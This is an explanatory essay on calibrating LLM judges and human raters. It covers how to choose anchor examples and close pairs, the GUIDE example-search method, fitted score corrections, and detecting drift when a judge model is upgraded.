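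The choice of examples matters, as do their labels and order, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend repeating the whole evaluation with at least four different sets of examples and reporting the average and the spread. They also recommend running the judge without examples for comparison, and checking its verdicts against human ones on the kind of answers it will grade.

How many sets a developer needs depends on how much the results vary. With one example in the prompt, the acceptance rates on NExT-QA had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The average of five runs has a standard error of 6.8 / √5, or about 3 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 46 runs. With four examples, leaving out the mostly Yes set, the standard deviation was 2.0 points, so four runs would give a standard error of 1 point.

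## Which examples to show, and how many

Averaging over several sets of examples makes a judge's results steadier, but someone still has to choose the examples in each set. People often recommend outputs close to the line between two scores. NAEP includes them in its practice sets, and OpenAI often uses requests near a decision boundary as examples in its Model Spec. A simple model shows why this could work and what it depends on.

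### Why a close pair should help

Suppose we could measure the quality of a chatbot's reply from 0 to 1, and an expert panel gives a 3 to replies below some cutoff and a 4 to replies above it. A grader who doesn't know the cutoff sees two anchors, one with a quality of 0.3 and a score of 3, and the other with a quality of 0.8 and a score of 4. The cutoff could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, so the grader can't be sure how to score replies in that range, which is half the scale. If the anchors have qualities of 0.52 and 0.58 instead, the grader is unsure only about replies in a range 0.06 wide.

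The natural guess for the cutoff is the middle of the gap, which is 0.55 for both pairs. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, this guess will be off by a quarter of the gap's width on average, or 0.125 for the wide pair and 0.015 for the close one. If replies are spread evenly over the scale, the grader would misgrade about 12.5% of them after seeing the wide pair and 1.5% after seeing the close pair.

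Close pairs also save space in a prompt. If a developer picks *n* anchors at random from replies spread evenly over the scale, the gap around a cutoff will be about 2 / (*n* + 1) wide on average. Narrowing it to 0.06 takes about 32 random anchors, but only one well-chosen pair. Random anchors narrow the gap around every cutoff at once, though, so on a five-point scale, which has four cutoffs, the fairer comparison is 32 random anchors against 8 chosen ones.

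The benefit shrinks if few replies fall in the gap. A safety judge that sees only harmless small talk and step-by-step instructions for crimes would do equally well with either pair.

### When a close pair misleads

A close pair is useful only if the panel scored both replies correctly, which is least certain near the cutoff, where raters disagree most. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.55 and each expert misjudges quality by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. An expert will misscore a reply at 0.3 or 0.8 less than 1% of the time, but one at 0.52 or 0.58 about 38% of the time. A majority vote of five experts will still be wrong about each of the close replies 29% of the time. The vote will get both scores right only about half the time and will swap them about 8% of the time. A grader who sees the better reply with the lower score may conclude that the panel cares about something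 else, such as length.

The grader also has to be able to see the difference between the two examples. If the grader misjudges quality as much as the experts do, the reply at 0.52 will look better than the one at 0.58 about a third of the time. Close pairs are therefore a poor choice for a task like grading the Durham physics essays, whose markers barely agreed on how to rank them.

Real rubrics usually involve more than one kind of quality. Suppose a reply about paracetamol is rated from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for warnings, and the panel combines the two ratings into one score. Both anchor replies have an accuracy of 0.9. The one with a warnings rating of 0.52 gets a 3, and the one with 0.58 gets a 4. The next reply to be graded has an accuracy of 0.6 and a warnings rating of 0.8.

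If the panel adds the two ratings and requires a total of 1.45 for a 4, the new reply has 1.40 and gets a 3. If the panel counts warnings twice and requires 2.0, the reply has 2.2 and gets a 4. Both rules fit the anchors, because one pair fixes the line between a 3 and a 4 at only one point. A second pair with a different accuracy would show how the panel weighs the two criteria, if the line is straight. With two criteria and a five-point scale, that could mean eight pairs, or 16 examples. Writing down that warnings count twice would often be easier for the panel.

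### An automatic search for close pairs

Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method called GUIDE in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*. GUIDE looks for close pairs and writes a reason for each score. It works on one exam question or rubric criterion at a time and starts from answers that people have already scored. Three fifths of these answers can become examples, one fifth is for comparing sets of examples during the search, and one fifth is for the final test.

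The search runs for five rounds, and each round has these steps:

1. The program tries some random sets of 4 to 16 examples and records how accurately the judge grades the comparison answers with each set. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these results to predict how well other sets would do.
2. The program makes variations on the best set so far. For each example in the set, it looks for an answer with very similar text and a score one point higher or lower. It either adds that answer or swaps it in. It also tries other small changes and some new random sets.
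3. The program tests the most promising variation, updates its predictions and repeats the process until it has tested 32 sets.
4. With the best set as a guide, a language model writes a new reason for the score of every answer in the stock. These go into the next round.

To choose the most promising variation, the program calculates the **expected improvement**:

expected improvement = (*m* − *b*) × Φ(*z*) + *s* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*m* − *b*) / *s*

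Here, *m* is the predicted result for the set, *s* is the uncertainty of the prediction, and *b* is the best result so far. Φ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ is the height of the normal curve at *z*. Suppose the best result so far is 0.80. A set with a predicted result of 0.81 and an uncertainty of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.0108. A set with a lower predicted result, 0.78, but an uncertainty of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.0115, so the program tests the second set. It may well turn out worse than the first, but it is more likely to be much better.

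The search favours accurate sets, short sets and sets with many close pairs. Accuracy decides the final choice, and close pairs only break ties.

The language model is instructed to explain each score by comparing it with the neighbouring scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reason for a 1 has to explain why the answer deserves more than a 0 and what it lacks for a 2. The model is given the human score before it writes the reason, so it will probably justify a mistaken score as readily as a correct one.

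### How well GUIDE works

Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, as the judge. The physics dataset had 314 high school students' answers to a question about electrical interactions, each marked yes or no for 11 ideas. The chemistry dataset had two tasks, each graded on two aspects. The third dataset had four tasks about how teachers interpret mathematics teaching. These tasks used scores from 0 to 2 and had 163 to 236 answers each.

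| Method | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' examples as provided | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Examples as different from one another as possible | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| BRIDGE, a similar search without close pairs | 81% or 90% | 76% | 66% |
| GUIDE | 92% | 80% | 71% |

The table shows how often the judge's score exactly matched the human score. Physics had no expert examples, so its top row presumably means no examples at all. For BRIDGE on physics, Chu and colleagues report 90% accuracy and a 19% error rate, which can't both be right for a yes-or-no label. GUIDE also outperformed random sets and a method that picked the most similar examples for each new answer.

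GUIDE's lead over BRIDGE is less certain than its lead over the experts' examples. The final test had only about 35 answers for each chemistry task, or about 140 gradings, so a 4-point lead means about 6 more correct grades. BRIDGE, which doesn't look for close pairs, achieved more than half of GUIDE's improvement over the experts' examples. It tests many sets of examples against human scores and keeps what works. A developer can do a simple version of this by hand.

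GUIDE's extra improvement could come from the close pairs or from the reasons. Chu and colleagues mention experiments that removed parts of the method but don't report the results. They could separate the two effects by giving GUIDE's examples ordinary reasons and BRIDGE's examples reasons that rule out the neighbouring scores.

The evidence offered for the close pairs is that GUIDE reduced the share of grades that were off by one point, from 31% with the experts' examples to 20% in chemistry and from 37% to 28% in teacher education. But on a scale from 0 to 2, nearly all mistakes are off by one, so any method that improves accuracy will reduce them. BRIDGE also reduced them, to 24% and 32%. A better test would compare the methods on answers on which the human graders disagreed.

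GUIDE pairs answers with similar text, which can differ a lot in quality, so its pairs are also not quite the close pairs in the argument above. Suppose one student writes that a balloon sticks to a wall because opposite charges attract, and another writes that it's because like charges attract. The answers differ by one word, but the second has the physics backwards. Such a pair shows which difference matters, because the answers are otherwise the same. When a rubric has several criteria, that may be more useful than showing exactly where the line is, which the pair doesn't do.

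The search could also pick up scoring mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the human scores are wrong, and that 10% of all pairs with similar text should have different scores. On a yes-or-no scale, about 9% of the similar pairs will differ in score for good reason, and another 8.6% will differ only because one score is wrong. Nearly half of the pairs that look useful would be the result of a scoring mistake. GUIDE partly protects against this, because an example with a wrong score should make the judge less accurate and drop out of the search. With so few answers to test each set on, though, some mistakes could survive. Having an expert check the final examples would be sensible, since there are at most 16.

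Chu and colleagues say that a search usually costs $5 to $8 per question. The human scores it relies on probably cost more than that. GUIDE needs only a few examples in the prompt, but finding and testing them took at least 130 scored answers per task.

### What a full anchor entry looks like

The clearest example of anchors with reasons is in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. Evidence-centered design is a way of making tests that treats each score as the conclusion of an argument and the student's work as the evidence. The researchers used this principle to write a prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, which then scored stories by students in grades 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 4.

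Grade 6 students had read a story in which a babysitter frees a boy named Connor, who is stuck between a washing machine and a dryer. They had to retell it from another character's point of view. The prompt has one anchor for each score, and two human raters agreed on the score of each anchor. Here is a summary of the entry for a 3:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Response | Connor describes the game of hide and seek, getting stuck and being rescued |
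| Evidence | The story has dialogue, Connor's thoughts, a clear order of events and details from the original, but also noticeable errors |
| Reason | It is a complete narrative that develops its events, as a 3 requires. The language isn't precise enough for a 4, and there are too many errors |
| Score | 3 |

The reason given explains why the story scores below a 4, as GUIDE's reasons would. The reasons for the other four anchors explain only how each story matches the description of its own score.

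The anchor that scored 0 is a few lines a student copied from the original story, with several spelling mistakes. A judge that saw only the text and the score might think the student lost marks for spelling. The reason given with the anchor is that the student copied the text and didn't write a new story.

The five anchors also get steadily longer as the score goes up, from under 60 words to over 400. To keep the judge from rewarding length, the prompt includes an instruction to count extra text only if it adds something the rubric requires.

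The researchers compared this prompt with a plain one that had the same five essays and scores but no reasons. They also tested both kinds of prompt without examples. They used each prompt to score 500 essays per grade. Two human raters had agreed on about 91% of the essays, so the human scores were much more reliable than in the Durham study.

| Prompt | Exact match with human score | Quadratic weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
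|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 46% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Plain, five scored essays | 48% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Evidence-centered, no examples | 53% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Evidence-centered, five essays with scores and reasons | 70% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

These are averages over the three grades. Adding scored essays to the plain prompt raised exact agreement by only about 2 points. The evidence-centered instructions raised it by about 8 points without any examples. If these effects added up, the full prompt would reach about 56%, but it reached 70%. It also ranked the essays much better, so its anchors did more than set the level of the scores.

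The reasons most likely explain the extra 14 points, but the study can't confirm this. The anchors in the full prompt also show the judge how to lay out its answer, with the evidence before the score, and the instructions may help it use examples better in general. Putting the same five essays into the evidence-centered prompt with only their scores would settle the question.

The grade 6 results for individual scores show more clearly what changed. The table shows how many of the 100 essays at each human score the judge scored correctly.

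| Human score | Plain, no examples | Plain, five essays | Evidence-centered, no examples | Evidence-centered, five essays with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 62 |
| 1 | 75 | 65 | 76 | 59 |
| 2 | 75 | 61 | 82 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 44 | 61 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

The biggest improvements were at the two ends of the scale. The evidence-centered instructions include a check for copying, but on their own they hardly helped the judge recognise a 0. The copied anchor in the plain prompt hardly helped either. The judge did much better with the instructions, the anchor and the reason together. The top score followed a similar pattern. With the plain prompt, the judge almost never gave a 4, even though the prompt included an example essay scored 4.

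The full prompt was worse at recognising a 1, often giving these essays a 2, and it still missed more than half of the 4s. Close pairs might help, since the prompt had only one example for each score and nothing to show where one score ended and the next began.

The study also tested prompts that told the judge to reason step by step before scoring, without any examples. With the plain version of this prompt, which did worst of all, the judge gave about 59% of the essays a 2, compared with 20% for the human raters. Asking a judge for reasons evidently does not replace showing it examples of good reasons.

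The study covers only one model and one writing task per grade, and every anchor was an answer to the same task as the essays the judge scored.

### Hundreds of examples

Some developers include a great many examples to avoid having to choose among them. In an early test of this approach, Song, Zheng and colleagues (*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, 2024) asked GPT-4o to rate LLaMA3-70B's answers to school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings changed when it rated the same answers again.

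The researchers then added examples to the prompt, usually between 1 and 128 of them. Each had a problem, an answer, and a rating and reason that GPT-4o had produced earlier. Two runs gave the same rating more often as the number of examples increased, though the improvement stopped by 256. In a second version, most of the examples had only a problem and an answer, and adding more of those hardly changed consistency.

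This comparison can't show that reasons matter, because the bare examples also lacked ratings, and a judge is unlikely to learn how to use a ten-point scale from unscored answers. Testing examples with ratings but no reasons would have been more informative.

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency may be enough because fully accurate ratings are hard to get, but a judge can be consistently wrong, as Ruth is. If most of the examples had the same rating, majority-label bias alone could make a judge more consistent. Maths problems have known answers, so the researchers could have checked whether wrong answers got lower ratings, but they report no such check.

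They did compare the quality of GPT-4o's evaluations with and without examples, and the evaluations written with many examples won more often. Quality was still improving at 256 and 512 examples, even though consistency was not. But GPT-4o wrote the example evaluations, wrote the new evaluations and judged which new ones were better. Those written with many examples may have won because they resembled what GPT-4o usually writes.

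Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two evaluations, and separately swapped the labels "A" and "B", because GPT-4o tended to favour certain positions and letters. Neither swap removes any preference GPT-4o has for its own style, so the study is weak evidence of whether people would agree with the ratings.

### How many examples are enough

More recent evidence suggests that adding examples often makes little difference. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 LLM judges on 20 datasets, including news summaries, abusive messages, images and speech. Not every judge could handle every kind of data, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs.

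Their test checks whether a judge could replace one of the people who labelled the data. For each item, it draws three human labels and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares agreement before and after the replacement, using Krippendorff's alpha. The judge may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. For the news summaries, human agreement was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and the judge could add up to 0.04. To pass, it would have to keep agreement reliably above 0.56.

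Judges passed in 37.3% of the pairs without examples and in 35.3% with a few examples. Pass rates for individual models changed more. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 65% of its datasets without examples and on 80% with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 41% to 29%. These changes amount to three datasets for Gemini and two for Luna, so they could be due to chance.

A pass-or-fail test can miss smaller improvements, and for some datasets the task itself is hard. No judge passed on the persuasion dataset with any kind of prompt. Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found that more could help, but the effect was mixed and varied by dataset. Taking the majority verdict from three prompts, only one of which had examples, raised the pass rate to 41.3%.

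Too many examples can also do harm. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program should do, and non-functional ones, which describe qualities such as speed or security. The prompts had up to 160 examples, balanced between the two types.

On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, got worse from the start. On the other dataset, with more than 20 examples, it guessed or gave every requirement the same label.

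The decline may be due less to the number of examples than to their quality. For each requirement, the researchers added the examples with the most similar wording first, so each increase brought in less relevant ones. A prompt with 160 equally relevant examples might not lead to the same decline.

In this task, examples chosen for similar wording worked better than random ones for six of the seven models, although GUIDE did better than a method that also looked for similar examples. The tasks may explain the difference. A requirement about passwords is probably about security, whichever words surround it, but a good and a bad answer to an exam question can use almost the same words. Choosing new examples for every answer also means that two equally good answers may be judged by different standards. GUIDE avoids this by using one fixed set for all answers.

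GUIDE's sets had between 4 and 16 examples, the essay prompt had 5, and several of Tang and colleagues' models did best with roughly that many. A developer could start in this range, with written reasons and a close pair at the line that matters most, such as between a pass and a fail. The results for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B show that the best number can differ a lot between models, so it's worth testing a few set sizes on outputs that people have already scored, and again when the judge model changes.

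## Using anchors to correct and monitor a grader's scores

A developer can put outputs that people have already scored (anchors) in the judge's prompt, which can change how it grades. The developer can instead keep the anchors out of the prompt, use them to measure how far the judge's scores are from the agreed ones, and correct for the difference without changing the judge.

An anchor shown to a grader as an example can't also be used to check its scores. If the prompt includes the ibuprofen reply and its score of 3, a judge that gives the reply a 3 may just have copied the number. NAEP raters likewise study one set of papers and take their qualifying test on another. A developer who uses held-back anchors to work out a correction needs a third set to test it on, because a correction usually looks slightly better than it is on the anchors it came from.

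### A straight-line correction

Suppose an LLM judge gives three held-back replies a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the agreed scores are 3, 3.5 and 4. The judge is right about the best reply but too harsh on the others, so adding the same amount to every score won't work. Each extra point from the judge is worth only half a point on the agreed scale, so the correction has to halve the judge's score. It also has to turn a 2 into a 3, so it has to add 2:

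corrected score = 2 + 0.5 × judge's score

Real scores rarely fall exactly on a line. The usual solution is least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared error on the anchors:

slope = *r* × (standard deviation of agreed scores / standard deviation of judge's scores)

constant = average agreed score − slope × average judge's score

*r* is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. In the example, *r* is 1 and the agreed scores are half as spread out as the judge's, so the slope is 0.5. The agreed scores average 3.5 and the judge's average 3, so the constant is 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.

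The constant and the slope can repair severity and spread, but they can't repair the order. If the judge scores one reply *d* points above another, the corrected scores differ by slope × *d*, and with a positive slope the better-scored reply stays ahead. Rank correlation is therefore exactly the same before and after. (A negative slope would reverse the order, but it more likely means that something is wrong with the judge or the anchors.)

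For Ruth's scores on replies A to E, the line has a slope of 1 and a constant of 1, and it corrects all five. For Omar's scores, the slope is 0.67 and the constant is 1. His 3s stay at 3 and his 4s become 3.67, so reply A, the most harmful, still ties for the top score. His mean absolute error rises from 0.60 to 0.67 because the line minimises squared errors rather than absolute errors.

### How much a correction recovers

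Sunkavalli's audit of 12 LLM judges tested several corrections on Brazilian essays. The audit was preregistered, but the tests of corrections came later and are exploratory. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays an average of 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. This is the 219-point gap described earlier. The two models' correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53.

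| Correction | Anchors | Root mean squared error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add the same amount to every score | 10 | 167 |
| Add the same amount to every score | 30 | 162 |
| Add the same amount to every score | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

These are averages over the 12 judges, on essays not used in the correction. Thirty anchors reduced the error almost as much as 100 did. A short calculation shows why. An adjustment based on *n* anchors leaves an error of about *d* × √(1 + 1/*n*), where *d* is the error that would remain after a perfect adjustment for severity. For *d* = 160, this gives 168, 163 and 161 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, close to what Sunkavalli found.

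Ten anchors may still be too few, because the adjustment itself is typically off by 160 / √10, or about 51 points. This adds little to the overall error, but it shifts every essay's score in the same direction and could change who passes. With 100 anchors, the adjustment is typically off by 16 points.

More anchors would not have made the straight line much better. Going by Sunkavalli's figures, the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180. The best possible line leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − *r*²), which is 154 for a typical correlation of 0.52. The remaining error comes from how the judges ranked the essays. Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180, which is lower than the uncorrected judges' error.

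The correction in the last row of the table did worse, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. But any correction that gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores would have an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or 176 points, even with unlimited anchors. The straight-line correction avoids this by pulling scores towards the middle. This suits a developer who wants each score to be as close as possible to the human score, but it leaves too few very high and very low scores, so it would work badly for counting excellent essays.

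With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After a fixed adjustment to its scores based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Averaging several runs of the judge doesn't solve this either.

### Examples in the prompt or a fitted mapping

If a developer must choose one use for a set of scored outputs, correcting the judge's answers may work better than adding examples to its prompt. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 29 tasks, such as rating summaries, translations and medical chatbot replies. The judges were Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old.

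Their correction works on labels instead of numbers. Mathematically it's a linear mapping, but in practice it replaces each of the judge's labels with the one people most often gave the same items. For example, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", so the mapping turned "non-serious" into "not medical". Unlike a straight line with a positive slope, it can reverse the order of two scores if people rated the judge's 4s below its 3s. It still can't separate two outputs that the judge gave the same label.

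For each task, the researchers usually fitted the mapping on 100 items and tested it on 300 others, then repeated this with ten random splits. They also tried adding one example of each label to the prompt, always one on which the human raters had agreed. Here are some of the results for Llama 3, as the percentage of labels that matched the human ones:

| Task | Neither | Examples in prompt | Fitted mapping |
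|---|---|---|---|
| Type of medical reply | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| Fluency of summaries | 3% | 5% | 80% |
| Coherence of summaries | 41% | 27% | 40% |
| Helpfulness of feedback answers | 47% | 45% | 52% |
| Quality of translations | 17% | 25% | 24% |

Across all tasks, the examples raised average agreement by 0.8 points for Claude and 1.1 for Mixtral, and lowered it by 1.4 for Llama. The effect varied so much between tasks that none of these averages is clearly different from zero. The mapping improved agreement on 72% to 83% of the tasks, depending on the model.

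van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142% from the mapping, but a few tasks account for most of it. Going from 3% to 80% on fluency counts as an improvement of about 3,000%. Llama's median gain was about 5 percentage points.

The largest gains may not be very useful either. On fluency, all three models ended up between 79.7% and 80.2%. On the risk level of medical questions, they started between 21% and 43% and ended between 85.0% and 85.3%. The results would be this close if the mapping gave nearly every item the most common human label. A judge that does this has high agreement with humans but can't find the rare bad output. The study doesn't report the agreement from giving every item that label, which would show whether this happened.

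The comparison also gave the mapping more information, because 100 labelled items show how common each label is and one example of each doesn't. A small sample is enough to correct a huge bias, but it can easily make a small one worse. With only 20 labelled items, the mapping still raised Llama's agreement on fluency to 77%, but in another dataset it lowered Llama's agreement on all four measures of news summaries.

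A developer can also use both methods. Fitting the mapping after adding examples improved agreement on 76% to 90% of the tasks, compared with the examples alone. The developer needs to fit the mapping to scores the judge gave with the final prompt, because different examples can make the judge harsher or more lenient.

### When the judge model changes

A correction also applies to only one version of the judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score changed in every pair.

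| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest change was 13% of the scale. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next might conclude that its students had become much worse writers. Newer models weren't consistently harsher or more lenient, so no single correction works for every upgrade.

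Some upgrades bring a judge closer to the human scores. Nova Lite's scores were 148 points too low, while Nova 2 Lite's were only 23 points too low. But a developer who kept adding 148 points to every score after the upgrade would get scores 125 points too high.

The simplest check is to have both versions score the same essays and look at the average change. Comparing each essay with itself removes most of the variation between essays, so the check needs few essays. In the audit, the changes on individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. With 20 essays, the average change has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, and a shift has to be roughly twice that size to stand out from noise. In simulations, checking 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

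This check only compares the judge's current scores with its earlier ones, so it doesn't require agreed scores. The developer does need them to find out which version of the judge is closer to the standard and to work out a new correction.

Sunkavalli expected upgrades to change severity while leaving quadratic weighted kappa about the same, which would make them hard to notice. But kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases. Kappa can therefore serve as a warning too, but it took more essays to detect the same shift and doesn't show whether the judge became harsher or more lenient.

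A developer can't always rerun the old version of a judge for comparison. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the audit, when its provider restricted access. It's safer to save the judge's scores on a fixed set of anchors while the judge is still available.

### Telling a worse product from a harsher judge

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to monitor its chatbot, and the average score starts to fall. Either the chatbot has gotten worse or the judge has become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses held-back anchors to tell the two apart. The anchors are old chatbot replies with human scores, and the judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals. Those replies stay the same even if the chatbot changes, so if the judge's scores for them shift, the judge must have changed.

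The company will want to check for a change after every new score, but an ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the company uses the test once. When Li applied one after every anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

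1 + *λ* × (usual gap − new gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With a *λ* of 1, a usual gap of 0.5 and a new gap of 0.4, the money grows by 10%, and 49 such results in a row would turn $1 into more than $100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks. Li's judge scored chatbot replies on five criteria, and two gamblers bet on each criterion, one in each direction. With ten gamblers, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

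Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 replies, with a real change of judge after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five replies, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 replies. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 replies, it detected the change in only 4 runs.

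A harsher judge is harder to identify as the cause because it also sets off the chatbot alarm. Li attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of replies after the chatbot alarm. With a limit of 300 replies, this rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt. When Li used too few anchors in a similar test, the chatbot alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and the rule pointed to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

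If both have changed, the rule still flags only the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the chatbot. The company then has to correct the judge and check the chatbot again.

### Drift in human raters

As people score, they can change how they interpret and apply the same criteria, which is called rater drift. To prevent this, NAEP trainers have the whole team score 10 to 20 papers after any long break, even lunch, according to NCES's *Calibration*. The trainer reviews the results and goes over the standards again if necessary. Trainers can also choose papers that deal with a problem they have noticed in the team's recent scoring.

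Such frequent checks may not always be necessary. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 experienced raters each score up to 630 essays from the American graduate admissions test. The effect of first-day calibration seemed to last at least three days of scoring, and they concluded that daily calibration might be unnecessary. That result may not hold for new raters, or for a team that moves from one question to the next as NAEP's does.

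Short calibration tests can be fairly informative. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring Accuracy* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 87% of 45 GRE raters got the same pass or fail result on a 10-essay test as on a 75-essay test. The longer test was better at predicting how accurately they scored another 100 essays.

Raters know when they are taking a calibration test, so they may be more careful than usual. Scoring programmes therefore also mix essays that experts have already scored into the ordinary work. Depending on how a rater does on these essays, the programme may retrain or dismiss the rater, or have their essays rescored, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020).

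Seeded essays can reveal drift that is missed when two raters score the same essay. If Ruth and Omar both become more lenient over an afternoon, they may agree with each other as often as ever, but their scores on the seeded essays will rise above the experts'. If the differences between Ruth's scores and the experts' have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, her supervisor can use 20 seeded essays to estimate her average severity to within about 0.3 points.

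Programmes that use the same question in different years can also have the new raters re-score some old papers. If the new scores are lower on average, the programme can add the difference to this year's scores. But programmes often select equal numbers of papers at each original score, and Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that this can make the usual agreement rates and t-tests misleading.

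For example, suppose few papers deserve a 5, and half of those that got one deserved a 4 but had a generous rater. New raters with the same standard will give many of these papers a 4, so a sample with many old 5s can make the new raters look harsher. Weighting the papers by how common each score really was corrects the average, though the usual significance tests may still be unreliable. The same problem can affect an LLM judge if a developer selects equal numbers of anchors at each score and the agreed scores contain errors.

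### When the anchors should change

Grading can teach people what they want, so the agreed scores may need to change, although this section has so far treated any difference from them as the grader's error. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) use the term **criteria drift** for the way grading changes people's criteria. They watched nine people who build products with language models write criteria for grading a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but reading the outputs also gave them new criteria and changed what they meant by the old ones. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One said that everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria.

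Graders don't always improve when they change their minds. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that outputs could narrow people's attention to some criteria at the expense of others, and asked how much of the drift was just a reaction to the particular outputs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate. One participant seemed to value long answers and apparent effort more than correct facts.

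Suppose Ruth has graded 50 replies about painkillers, most of which list every possible interaction, and now wants to give the ibuprofen anchor a 2 instead of a 3. She may have realised that complete warnings are easy to provide and that chatbots should always give them, or the anchor may only look worse next to the replies she has just read. One way to find out is to ask other experts to re-score the anchor after reading her reason but not the 50 replies. If they also choose a 2, the panel has grounds for changing the anchor. If only people who have just read the 50 replies choose a 2, contrast is the likelier explanation, and Ruth probably needs a calibration set.

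If the official maximum dose of a drug goes down, an anchor that scored 5 for stating the old dose has to change. A mistake by the panel is also a good reason to change an anchor. If a new version of the judge disagrees with the anchors, that alone is not a good reason to change them, though it may be worth asking the panel to review the anchors with the largest differences.

A monitor like Li's can't detect that the standard is out of date. If the judge keeps giving the old dose a 5, its score will keep matching the old human score, and the monitor won't raise an alarm. Someone has to re-score a few of the anchors from time to time, ideally without seeing their previous scores.

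After a panel changes its anchors, the developer can keep old and new scores comparable by having the judge re-score the old outputs, using the new anchors if its prompt includes any. The developer must also refit the correction. If there are too many old outputs to re-score, the developer can at least re-score a random sample under both the old and new standards to see how much of any later rise or fall comes from the new anchors.

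## Grading outputs unlike the examples

Ruth can use the ibuprofen anchor to score the paracetamol reply because both concern a common painkiller, give the right dose and leave out a warning. But no anchor set covers everything, and most of the replies she grades won't match an anchor this closely.

### What could carry over

An output can differ from the anchors in topic, quality, or the way it is good or bad. Graders could still learn a criterion from the anchors, such as penalizing missing warnings, or a sense of scale, such as how many points to deduct for each missing warning. They could also pick up a surface feature, such as length or tone, that happened to accompany high scores.

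Suppose the next reply is about the notice a landlord must give a tenant, and it states the usual period correctly but leaves out an important exception. Ruth can apply the criterion she learned from the ibuprofen anchor, since this reply also omits something the user needs to know. But the two replies may not deserve the same score, because a missing warning about stomach ulcers could put someone in hospital, while the missing exception might cost a tenant a month's rent. If she learned only that good replies mention a pharmacist, the anchor won't help her grade this reply.

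With a new level of quality, the grader has to extend the scale beyond the anchors. Suppose a grader has anchors for a 2 and a 3, and typically misjudges the quality of each by a quarter of a point. If the errors are independent and the grader extends the scale evenly, the typical error for a new reply is:

error = 0.25 × √((1 − *t*)² + *t*²)

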